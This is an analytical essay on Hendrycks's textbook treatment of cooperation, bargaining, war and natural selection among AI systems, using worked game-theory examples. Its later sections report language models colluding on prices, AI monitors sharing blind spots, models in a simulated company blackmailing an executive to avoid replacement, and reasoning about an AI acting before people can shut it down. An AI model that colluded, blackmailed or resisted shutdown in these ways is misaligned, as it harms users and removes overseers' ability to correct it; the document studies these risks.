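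An exact copy of an AI system would have a relatedness of 1, so the rule favours helping it whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks concludes that AIs may become nepotistic, sharing resources with their own variants and neglecting people.

The rule applies only if helping spreads the information that caused the help. A gene for helping siblings spreads because the siblings have more offspring. A language model that favours its copies spreads only if this leads developers or users to run more copies of it. If nepotism makes agents less useful to customers, selection may work against it.

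### Laws, penalties and a dilemma that disappears

Hendrycks defines an institution as a large, deliberately designed structure that has a central logic and that the public accepts, such as a government or the United Nations. Institutions reward cooperation or punish defection, and he hopes laws and international agreements could make AI races less intense.

We can derive a condition like Nowak's for institutions that punish defectors. In the basic game, a player gains 1 by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the other player does. If an institution catches a fraction *s* of defectors and imposes a penalty *p*, cooperation becomes dominant when *sp* is greater than 1. An institution that catches half of all defectors therefore needs a penalty above 2. If it also punishes a quarter of cooperators by mistake, the penalty must be above 4. If it punishes cooperators and defectors at the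 same rate, no penalty is large enough to make cooperation dominant.

Hendrycks illustrates institutions with the Pacifist's Dilemma, from Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Two sides each choose between peace and attack. The table gives one side's payoffs in Pinker's version and in the textbook's (p. 411).

| One side's choice | Other side is peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
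| Peace, in Pinker's version | 5 | −100 |
| Peace, in the textbook's version | 105 | −100 |
| Attack, in both versions | 10 | −50 |

In Pinker's version, attacking is dominant because it yields 10 rather than 5 if the other side is peaceful, and −50 rather than −100 if the other side attacks. In the textbook's version, a side that expects peace does far better by staying peaceful, so mutual peace is already an equilibrium and the game has become a Stag Hunt. Each side should choose peace if it thinks the other is more than about 34% likely to do the same. The extra 100 seems to come from a later step in Pinker's argument, where trade makes peace more profitable.

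Hendrycks's next table adds a *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to keep the peace, and mutual peace is again worth 5. A reader comparing the two tables would conclude that the Leviathan makes each side 100 worse off, which is the opposite of the intended lesson. The matching web page, AI Safety Book's *Cooperation*, has a summary and review questions but no payoff tables, so it offers no correction.

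Pinker suggests a penalty for attacking that is three times the advantage of attacking over staying peaceful. Against a peaceful side, that advantage is 5, so the penalty is 15, as in the textbook. Against an attacker, the advantage is 50, so the penalty would be 150, but the textbook gives 200. Either number makes peace the dominant strategy.

A flat penalty of 15 would instead turn the game into a Stag Hunt, as the three-year penalty does for Alice and Bob. Peace would then be the better choice only if the other side is at least 78% likely to be peaceful.

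Pinker adds that a Leviathan helps only if it punishes aggression and leaves peaceful conduct alone. A ruler who took 15 from both sides whatever they did would make them poorer and leave attack as tempting as before. Hendrycks warns that institutions can also become corrupt or inefficient, and that people may exploit them, for instance through welfare fraud.

### An AI Leviathan

Hendrycks thinks people alone may not be strong enough to stop advanced AIs that seek dominance. He therefore considers an "AI Leviathan", a system or group of systems that would keep selfish AIs in check. The 2023 paper proposes something similar called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which cooperators band together to stop anyone who tries to exploit them.

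A Leviathan able to overpower every other AI system could probably resist people too. A weaker one would be easier to control but might lose to the systems it was meant to police. Hendrycks asks for a "symbiotic and transparent" relationship between the Leviathan and people but doesn't explain how to secure one. People might keep some control by supplying resources the Leviathan needed, but only as long as it could not get them elsewhere.

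A coalition of several AI systems avoids giving all the power to one, provided they do not collude. Suppose three systems share the task, each has a 10% chance of going along with an abuse of power, and an abuse needs all three. The risk is 0.1% if the chances are independent, but 10% if the three are copies that always make the same choice. Kin selection would also make exact copies the most loyal to each other, so a safe coalition should contain systems that differ.

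### Cooperation with whom?

Hendrycks's main point is that AIs can cooperate with each other without being safe for people. Exclusion is part of how the mechanisms work rather than just a possible side effect, because agents that helped everyone unconditionally would lose to defectors. Reciprocity survives because agents stop helping those who give nothing back. Reputation directs help to agents with good records, kin selection directs it to relatives, and group selection favours those who help their own group.

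People could be left out of all these arrangements. They might be too slow to return favours, have no score in a rating system built for AIs, share no code with the agents, and work for none of the companies. Training AIs to cooperate with each other could then increase the danger, because it would make them more effective as a group without giving them any reason to help people.

This argument is about what the mechanisms permit. Developers choose much of what the evolutionary models leave to chance, including whom an AI system helps, and they can train it to help people who give nothing in return. Whether competition would undo that training is a question about natural selection. Hendrycks also does not want AIs to defect against each other. The website describes cooperation between AIs as apparently necessary for them to operate autonomously, but "not an unalloyed good".

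The textbook includes a note on the theory that human morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation, with family duty coming from kin selection, for example, and gratitude from reciprocity. If the theory is right, the same pressures could give AIs a morality centred on other AIs, which may disappoint readers who hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral.

In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks argued that this hope depends on three premises: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. If each premise had an independent 70% chance of being true, there would be only a 34% chance that all three are true.

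### Early signs of collusion and favouritism

*Collective Action Problems* lists *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, as further reading. The report distinguishes three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate in a way that harms others.

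This taxonomy separates problems that Hendrycks discusses under the single heading of cooperation. The agents that withheld free help in Yadav and colleagues' experiments were miscoordinating, which more cooperation would have solved, whereas more cooperation makes collusion worse. The seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues identify are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and multi-agent security. Network effects involve who deals with whom, a question Hendrycks leaves out by dropping network reciprocity.

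The clearest evidence of collusion comes from pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let language models set prices for competing firms. The models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In a 2026 simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, language models ran competing vending machines and were told to make as much money as they could. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

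These agents colluded at the expense of customers, as human shopkeepers might. Each was still working for its own firm, so the experiments are not evidence that AIs side with other AIs against people.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that. They showed language models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers or films, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the AI-written version more often than human judges did. The models had nothing to gain from the choice, so the most likely cause is a preference for a familiar style. The effect on people could be much like that of nepotism, because a job applicant who didn't use AI might lose to one who did.

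Even an unintended bias matters when one AI system checks another. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and makes the same errors, 10% get through, even without collusion.

### Promises between developers

Cooperation between AI developers raises different questions from cooperation between AIs. Hendrycks gives the example of the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. The company promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" developer that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead.

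Such a promise can be in the interest of a company that is behind. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of winning a race that carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would be as bad for it as winning would be good. Racing is then worth an average of −0.16 of the prize to the company. If helping the leader would reduce the risk to 10%, helping is worth −0.10 even without a share of the prize, so it is better than racing. If helping would reduce the risk only to 25%, the company would need at least 12% of the prize to do as well as it would by racing.

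The leader also has to believe the promise, or it has no reason to slow down. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and safe enough, and no outsider can enforce the clause. OpenAI will be most tempted to find fault with a rival's values when that rival is about to win.

In November 2026, the leading companies began to discuss shared limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed level.

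On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in a public post. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They argue that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and say that OpenAI's pause in September had "a real competitive cost". In the post, they do not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty.

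Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfect alignment, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Like Hendrycks, they think that making each system well-behaved is not enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using text prediction as a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies can game it, and that the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn tasks such as writing code. The measure covers only the first stage, so a company could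 stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

Suppose that in the basic game, each of two companies gives up 1 in every round to respect the limit, which is worth 3 to the other, and that each stops respecting it for good once it catches the other cheating. If they catch every breach, the agreement holds as long as the chance of another round is at least 33%. If they catch a fraction *s* of breaches, that chance must be at least 1/(1 + 2*s*), which is 67% when they catch a quarter of breaches and 83% when they catch a tenth. An agreement that relies on a measure companies can game may therefore fail even if they expect to deal with each other for a long time.

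Outside inspectors could raise the detection rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, outlines a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to require such evaluators by law, along with audits and a speed limit. A law could also set the penalty that OpenAI's post leaves out. If inspectors caught a quarter of breaches, a penalty of more than 4 would be enough to deter them even in a single round.

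Inspection alone could be enough if the race is a Stag Hunt. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic cannot show whether it is, because a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to sign. Accepting inspectors who can publish what they find is better evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would have more to lose from it than an honest one.

An agreement between AI companies could also turn into collusion against everyone else. AI Safety Book's *Other Cooperation Mechanisms* warns of this risk in further ways to overcome competitive pressure, including the "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. A limit set just above what the leading models can do would barely restrict the leading companies, and safety tests that only large companies could afford would keep smaller rivals out. Inspectors who answer only to the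 companies could catch a company that cheated but would have little reason to object to a limit that was too high.

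## Bargaining failure, war and extortion

AI developers who agree on a limit must work out who will enforce it, as states must with every treaty. Hendrycks uses bargaining theory to explain how the lack of an enforcer can lead to war. The theory starts from the puzzle of why rational rivals fight at all. Fighting destroys things they could have shared, so they should always be able to find a deal that both prefer.

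In his example, a customer trips in a shop and sues the owner, with a 60% chance of winning $40,000. Each side would pay $10,000 in legal fees. On average, going to court would bring the customer $14,000 and cost the owner $34,000, so both do better with any settlement between those two figures.

Hendrycks uses the lawsuit to argue that conflict can be rational, since the owner should refuse to pay more than $34,000 and the customer should refuse to accept less than $14,000. But both would prefer any settlement between those amounts to going to court, so the example doesn't explain why they would fail to settle.

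### The range of possible deals

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) states the puzzle in general form. Two states, A and B, dispute a good worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost *c*₁ for A and *c*₂ for B. A prefers war to any share below *p* − *c*₁, and B prefers war to any deal that gives A more than *p* + *c*₂. The shares for A between these limits form the bargaining range. In the lawsuit, *p* is 0.6 and each side's fees are a quarter of the $40,000, so the range runs from 0.35 to 0.85 of that sum.

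The range is as wide as the combined cost of fighting, however unequal the two sides are. If A has a 90% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, A will get between 0.8 and 1. B still prefers this harsh peace to war. In this model, a stable imbalance changes only the terms of the peace, whereas Hendrycks writes that imbalances between agents make conflict more likely.

He also expects automated armies to make war easier for politicians, who would face less anger over lost lives. Making war less harmful to both sides narrows the range of settlements they would accept but doesn't close it. If what each side loses by fighting falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, and two rational sides could still settle.

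An explanation of war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, not just why war looked attractive to someone. Fearon argues that neither the absence of a world government nor the security dilemma explains this by itself. He assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling, that the two sides can divide the disputed good, and that each state acts as a single decision-maker.

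Hendrycks mentions this last assumption but not how much depends on it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models a state with two factions. Suppose the ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping power if it makes a deal and a 90% chance if the state wins a war. The state has a 70% chance of winning, the war would destroy 20% of the disputed good, and a faction that loses power gets nothing. War is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.504, to the ruling faction. Even a deal that gave the state the whole good would be worth only 0.5 to the faction, so it would reject any offer, although many deals would leave the country as a whole better off than war.

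### How large a power shift leads to war

An expected shift in power can also prevent a deal by creating a commitment problem. Hendrycks explains that a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand better terms, so a declining power may prefer to fight while it still can. His AI example is a state whose AI systems improve while its rival's do not. He adds that the United States may doubt the value of an agreement with China on AI regulation if it expects China to grow stronger.

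He doesn't say how large the shift must be. Suppose a good is worth 1 in each of two periods, a war would settle who gets it in both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 50% in the first period to 30% in the second, war now is worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 to it. The rising side can match this by giving it 0.7 now and 0.2 later. The rising side then keeps 1.1, more than the 0.9 it would get from war now, so it has good reason to make this offer.

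If the declining side's odds of winning fall from 90% to 10%, war now is worth 1.7 to it. The rising side can hand over the whole good, worth 1, in the first period, but after the shift it would rather fight than give up more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining side, less than war now.

| Number of periods | Declining side's odds | Value of war now | Most it can get from peace |
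|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fall from 50% to 30% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Fall from 90% to 10% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | Fall from 50% to 30% | 4.9 | 3.8 |

The last row has the same shift as the first, but it disadvantages the declining side for nine periods instead of one. In that case, peace would be possible only if war cost each side at least 0.65. A modest lead in AI could therefore be more dangerous than a large one if rivals expect it to last much longer.

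A diagram in the textbook shows a shift after which every deal gives the declining side less than it could win by fighting now. Such a shift is not sufficient for war either. In the first row of the table, the later deals give the declining side between 0.2 and 0.4, less than the 0.45 per period it would get from fighting, but the 0.7 it receives in advance makes up the difference.

Powell derives a similar condition for rivals who expect to deal with each other indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, a sudden shift in the odds leads to war when it exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). With 20% destroyed, the odds have to change by more than 25 percentage points, and with 5% destroyed, by just over 5. Less destructive, automated war would matter most here, because a smaller shift would be enough to start a war.

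Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and weaken Austria-Hungary, and Russia could not credibly promise otherwise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

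A rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by giving away part of its new strength. In classical diplomacy, one practice was for a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. With AI, a rising state could share models or computing power, though a state in the lead may consider sharing worse than the danger it removes.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, instead look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Such a promise is hard to make credible because the gains from breaking it could exceed any penalty that seems large today, and because a government's aims may change once it has that much power. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern AI models' behaviour, and changing how the government authorises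 the use of powerful systems.

They conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and easier if they are unsure. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can give such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The rival faces a 5% chance of being attacked this way, and a promise that halves the chance of use reduces that to 2.5%. This may be too low to justify a war that could turn nuclear. But a promise about survival doesn't cover the harsher trade terms or lost influence that a declining state would also have to accept.

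### Striking first

Hendrycks lists three sources of first-strike advantage. An attacker may want to stop a rival's rise, may suffer smaller losses than the defender, or may be more likely to win by attacking. The first is the power shift again. Fearon shows that the second narrows the set of stable deals, but that only the third creates a commitment problem.

Peace is stable only if neither side gains by attacking without warning. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 55% chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1 of the good's value. Each then needs at least 0.45 of the good to stay peaceful, which leaves room for a deal. If the attacker's chance is 65%, each needs 0.55, which adds up to more than the whole good. In general, no stable deal exists if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war.

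The textbook's payoff table for this problem, on page 421, contains none of these quantities:

| | Rival defends | Rival attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Attack first | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs in the table make attacking dominant, which is right only if the advantage is large enough to matter. The table is also too hopeful in one respect, because if the two sides played this game repeatedly, a 50% chance of another round would be enough to sustain peace. Fearon compares the real problem to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help them, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate in the next round.

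European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking in July 1914, but Fearon finds no sign that even they thought it made war inevitable. They had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Fearon considers it more plausible that first-strike advantages make war more likely by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, so that other problems can more easily prevent a deal.

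*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a conflict between people and an advanced AI system as a different game. People can trust the system or try to shut it down, and the system can cooperate or fight. The paper describes two equilibria, one peaceful and one in which each side attacks. This makes the game a Stag Hunt, and which equilibrium the two sides reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Fearon doubts that two states would fail to coordinate on peace in such a game, since they could talk to each other. Talk may be less useful with an AI system, because one that planned to seize control would also promise to cooperate.

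That game casts some doubt on the textbook's remedy. Hendrycks wants defence to have the advantage, and suggests building an incorruptible off-switch into advanced AI systems. An off-switch protects people, but it also lets them strike first against an AI system that aims to keep running. The system gains nothing by resisting a switch that always works, but if the switch works only when people act in time, the system has a reason to act before they do.

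Hendrycks's other AI examples are cyberattacks, where surprise is an advantage, and a state that attacks as soon as its AI gives it a lead, before its rivals catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race for such a lead with nuclear deterrence. In its nuclear case, leaving aside the cost of preparing the attack, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (1 − *π*)/*π* times the damage from retaliation, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. If *π* is 50%, the prize must be worth more than the damage, and if *π* is 10%, more than nine times the damage. There is no retaliation in the AI race because, by assumption, the winner dominates everyone else completely.

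The result follows from that assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* summarises a later argument by Fearon that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The paper adds that states might still be quick to attack in a crisis if they wrongly believed their weapons were vulnerable.

### Goods that nobody can divide

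Rivals can't always settle a dispute by dividing what they both want, just as two friends can share a sandwich but not a jacket. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI training system so powerful that whoever controls it will eventually dominate the world. The system would lose its advantage if the rivals split its computing power, so he concludes that fighting over the whole system may be rational.

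The textbook classifies indivisible goods as a commitment problem. Fearon treats them as a separate explanation for war, and the weakest of his three, because states can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Powell does classify them as a commitment problem, and he gives the reason that the textbook omits. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of capturing the training system in a war that would destroy 20% of the system's value. War is worth 0.48 to that state and 0.32 to its rival, while a lottery with the same odds and no war is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both states would therefore do better with the lottery, even though the system can't be divided, but the lottery fails because the loser would not accept the result.

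Hendrycks discusses side payments, but his example of a successful one came after a war. The United States paid Spain 20 million dollars for the Philippines in 1898, when the two countries had already fought. Fearon has a better example from the same year, when President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid that war.

The textbook's unsuccessful example, the Munich Agreement of 1938, involves a different commitment problem. Some goods are sources of power, so a state that gives up part of a border region will be weaker when its rival later asks for more. Hendrycks introduces commitment problems with a case of this kind, in which a rival that gains resources cannot credibly promise not to spend them on its army, but he doesn't connect it with Munich. Powell uses Czechoslovakia as an example of this problem. The powerful training system is also more like this kind of good than like the jacket.

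Powell finds that concessions of this kind need not end in war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, only a concession that shifts the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points is certain to cause war. States can trade access to AI chips in small steps, but they cannot do this with a single system that decides everything, so a deal would be easier before anyone has built one.

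### What each side knows

Two rivals who disagree about their chances of winning may find no deal that both will accept. In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each will accept anything above $30. If each is certain it will win, each demands at least $80, and no division can satisfy both.

Hendrycks distinguishes misinformation, which is false but not meant to deceive, from disinformation, which is meant to deceive. His example of misinformation is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when President Putin reportedly underestimated Ukrainian resistance. With AI, he writes, states may not know how powerful a rival's next model will be, unreliable military systems can hide an enemy's intentions, and AI systems may themselves deceive. He cites Meta's AI system Cicero, which misled other players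 in the board game Diplomacy.

Fearon's explanation combines two causes that Hendrycks treats separately, ignorance and the incentive to mislead. Ignorance alone shouldn't cause a war, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. But each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims and explaining its plans would have made those plans less likely to succeed. A state with a secret cyberweapon would have the same difficulty.

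The summits Hendrycks recommends for sharing information can help states that both want to learn about a shared danger, such as losing control of AI. They help less with questions on which each side gains by lying. To be believed, a state may have to do something costly, such as mobilising troops, which can itself bring war closer.

Better information doesn't always favour peace either. Powell recounts that in the 1930s British leaders became more willing to fight as they learned what Hitler wanted. A power shift can also cause a war between states that agree about their odds. Inspectors who measured a rival's lead in AI precisely would reduce the risk of war from uncertainty, but they might confirm that power was shifting. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is much like explaining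 why a coin came up heads.

The textbook's only payoff table on information, on page 424, seems to have been moved from another section by mistake, along with what reads like an author's note. The table has the same payoffs as Nowak's model of reputation, but uses *a* instead of *q* for the chance of knowing what a partner will do. It doesn't include war, the costs of fighting or a bargaining range.

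Hendrycks closes with inequality, a cause of conflict outside bargaining theory. He reports that people in American households with incomes below $15,000 are three times as likely to be victims of violent crime as those in households with incomes above $75,000. He suggests that AI systems might compete for status out of envy, even if material goods were plentiful. The crime figures show who the victims are, so they are weak evidence about why unequal rivals fight. He also gives no evidence that AI systems would feel envy.

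### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Their policy proposal responds to the fear of a power shift. They argue that a state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. In either case, other states have a reason to stop the project.

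They could start with covert operations that spoil training runs and, if those failed, attack the data centres. The three call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In bargaining terms, the proposal removes the need to rely on the rising state's promises by stopping its rise, rather than by making those promises credible.

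*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival succeeds, which the paper compares with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The paper recommends that states agree on steps of escalation, treat fully automated AI research as a line that no one may cross, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. The textbook recommends giving defence the advantage, but MAIM works only if AI projects remain easy to attack.

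Researchers at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, raised the leading objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If the loss is the same, the state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a finished project is worth 1 and finishing it will cost another 0.2. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, continuing is worth 1 − *s* − 0.2, which is negative when *s* is above 80%. The objection overlooks the money that a state saves by stopping, but the threat of sabotage still has to be very reliable. It also has to apply to both sides, because a state would continue at much worse odds if stopping meant that a rival would finish first and dominate.

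Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that keeps going. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions. This is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM deters states, since the benefits it describes are delay and information. They also say they don't expect any state to keep going against a robust response.

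AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's designers admit. A state that overestimates this progress may attack unnecessarily, and one that underestimates it may attack too late. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this makes conflict more likely, but reply that the same is true of any race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could slow development but probably not stop it permanently. It also argues that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

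How much states need any of this depends on how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of published views of that likelihood, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. RAND has published an alternative called AGI Rideout, which would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress.

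### Extortion by arithmetic

Some bargains succeed and still leave one side much worse off than the other. Hendrycks explains extortion using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who looks only at the previous round can choose its probabilities of cooperating to set a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

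Hendrycks's example is a strategy called Extort-2. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that Extort-2 cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 |
| Only Extort-2 cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With these numbers, Extort-2's average earnings above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, are always twice its partner's. If the partner always cooperates, Extort-2 cooperates in three quarters of the rounds and averages 3.5 points to the partner's 2.25. That is less than the 3 points the partner would get from a fair arrangement, but always cooperating is still its best reply to Extort-2.

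An extortionist can guarantee only that its payoff is no lower than its partner's, although Hendrycks writes that it can guarantee a higher one in any match. Against another extortionist, a tit-for-tat player or a player who always defects, both sides end up with a payoff of 1. A partner who refuses to be exploited gives up 1.25 points a round, but the extortionist loses 2.5. A partner known to be stubborn may therefore get a fair deal.

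How well extortionists do in a population depends on how many others they can exploit. If everyone else always cooperates, extortionists do better than their victims until they make up about 29% of the population, after which they meet each other too often. A lone extortionist among tit-for-tat players earns 1 point a round, while the tit-for-tat players earn 3 with each other. Hendrycks is right that extortionists can persist when they are rare or the group is small.

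Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund confirmed in 2013 that extortion can survive in very small populations. In larger ones it helped break up groups of defectors and then gave way to cooperation. When two separate populations played each other, extortion benefited the one that evolved more slowly. Hendrycks fears that AI systems will extort people, but AI systems change much faster than people, so this result, applied directly, would favour people. In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, people who played against extortionate programs held back their cooperation, and generous programs earned more in the long run.

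### From unequal shares to simulated minds

Hendrycks calls these findings "extremely worrying" and then discusses extortion in the ordinary sense, which means threatening to harm someone unless they give in. The worst Extort-2 can do over a long match is stop cooperating, which leaves its partner with 1 point, the same as if the two had never trusted each other. It therefore doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of extortion. Hendrycks's evidence from ransomware and hostage-taking is more relevant, because those crimes work by threatening new harm.

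Hendrycks then considers what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with enormous effects. An advanced AI system might create simulated minds that can suffer, and threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless another AI system or a person complied. Criminals already choose threats to suit their victims, and an extortionist able to make a worse threat would have a reason to make it. He adds that extortionists sometimes carry out their threats to remain credible.

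The argument requires that simulated minds can suffer, that an AI system could create many of them, that its target would care about them and believe the threat, and that the target could not commit to refusing. None of these conditions follows from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hendrycks says the probability may be low but doesn't estimate it.

He also suggests that an AI system with good values could be an easier victim, because it would care about all the simulated minds equally and would consider a threat to a billion of them much worse than a threat to a thousand. But he notes elsewhere that a system that cared about the far future might refuse every threat to discourage later ones.

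Refusing to give in to threats can deter extortion. Suppose an extortionist gains 10 from a successful threat and loses 5 by carrying out a failed one. Making threats is then worthwhile only if more than a third of targets give in. A group of AI systems known to refuse would rarely be threatened, but any member that was threatened would have to let the harm happen, and it might not be able to bear that alone.

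### Blackmail and escalation in tests

Experiments with language models provide more direct evidence. In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company, where each could read email and act on its own. In the main test, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and revealed something embarrassing about the executive's private life. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

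The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't measure how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer use blackmail in the same test, which is encouraging, although they may also be better at recognising a well-known test.

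This blackmail was a single threat, based on private information, by a model with something to lose. Blackmail of this kind does not require the arithmetic of Extort-2 and is closer to the reputational extortion that Hendrycks describes in his discussion of cooperation.

In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models often signalled one thing and did another, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Even when they were losing, the models never chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw, and at most reduced the level of violence.

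Rational players with a bargaining range should sometimes make concessions, so costs and odds alone can't easily explain these results. The models had no country to lose, and they may have learned from stories and strategy texts that leaders stand firm in a crisis. The results matched the theory most clearly when games had time limits. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, much as a declining power might if it expects its position to worsen.

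## Natural selection among AI systems

In the models of races, bargaining and extortion, the players' characters are mostly fixed. With the last tool in Chapter 7, evolutionary theory, Hendrycks considers which kinds of AI system become common if competition goes on for many generations. His argument has six steps:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New AI systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of AI system spread more than others.
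4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. Competition will therefore tend to produce selfish AI systems.

The argument comes from the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave a shorter version in the *Overview* that year. In the original paper, Hendrycks compared AI systems with people, noting for example that computer chips work at least a million times faster than neurons. The textbook makes a narrower claim, leaving out most of this comparison and concentrating on which AI systems will outcompete others.

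### Conditions that are easy to meet

The first three steps are conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Hendrycks calls them variation, retention and differential fitness. Fitness here means only how much a variant spreads compared with others. Hendrycks points out that sea sponges are neither fast nor clever but have survived for hundreds of millions of years.

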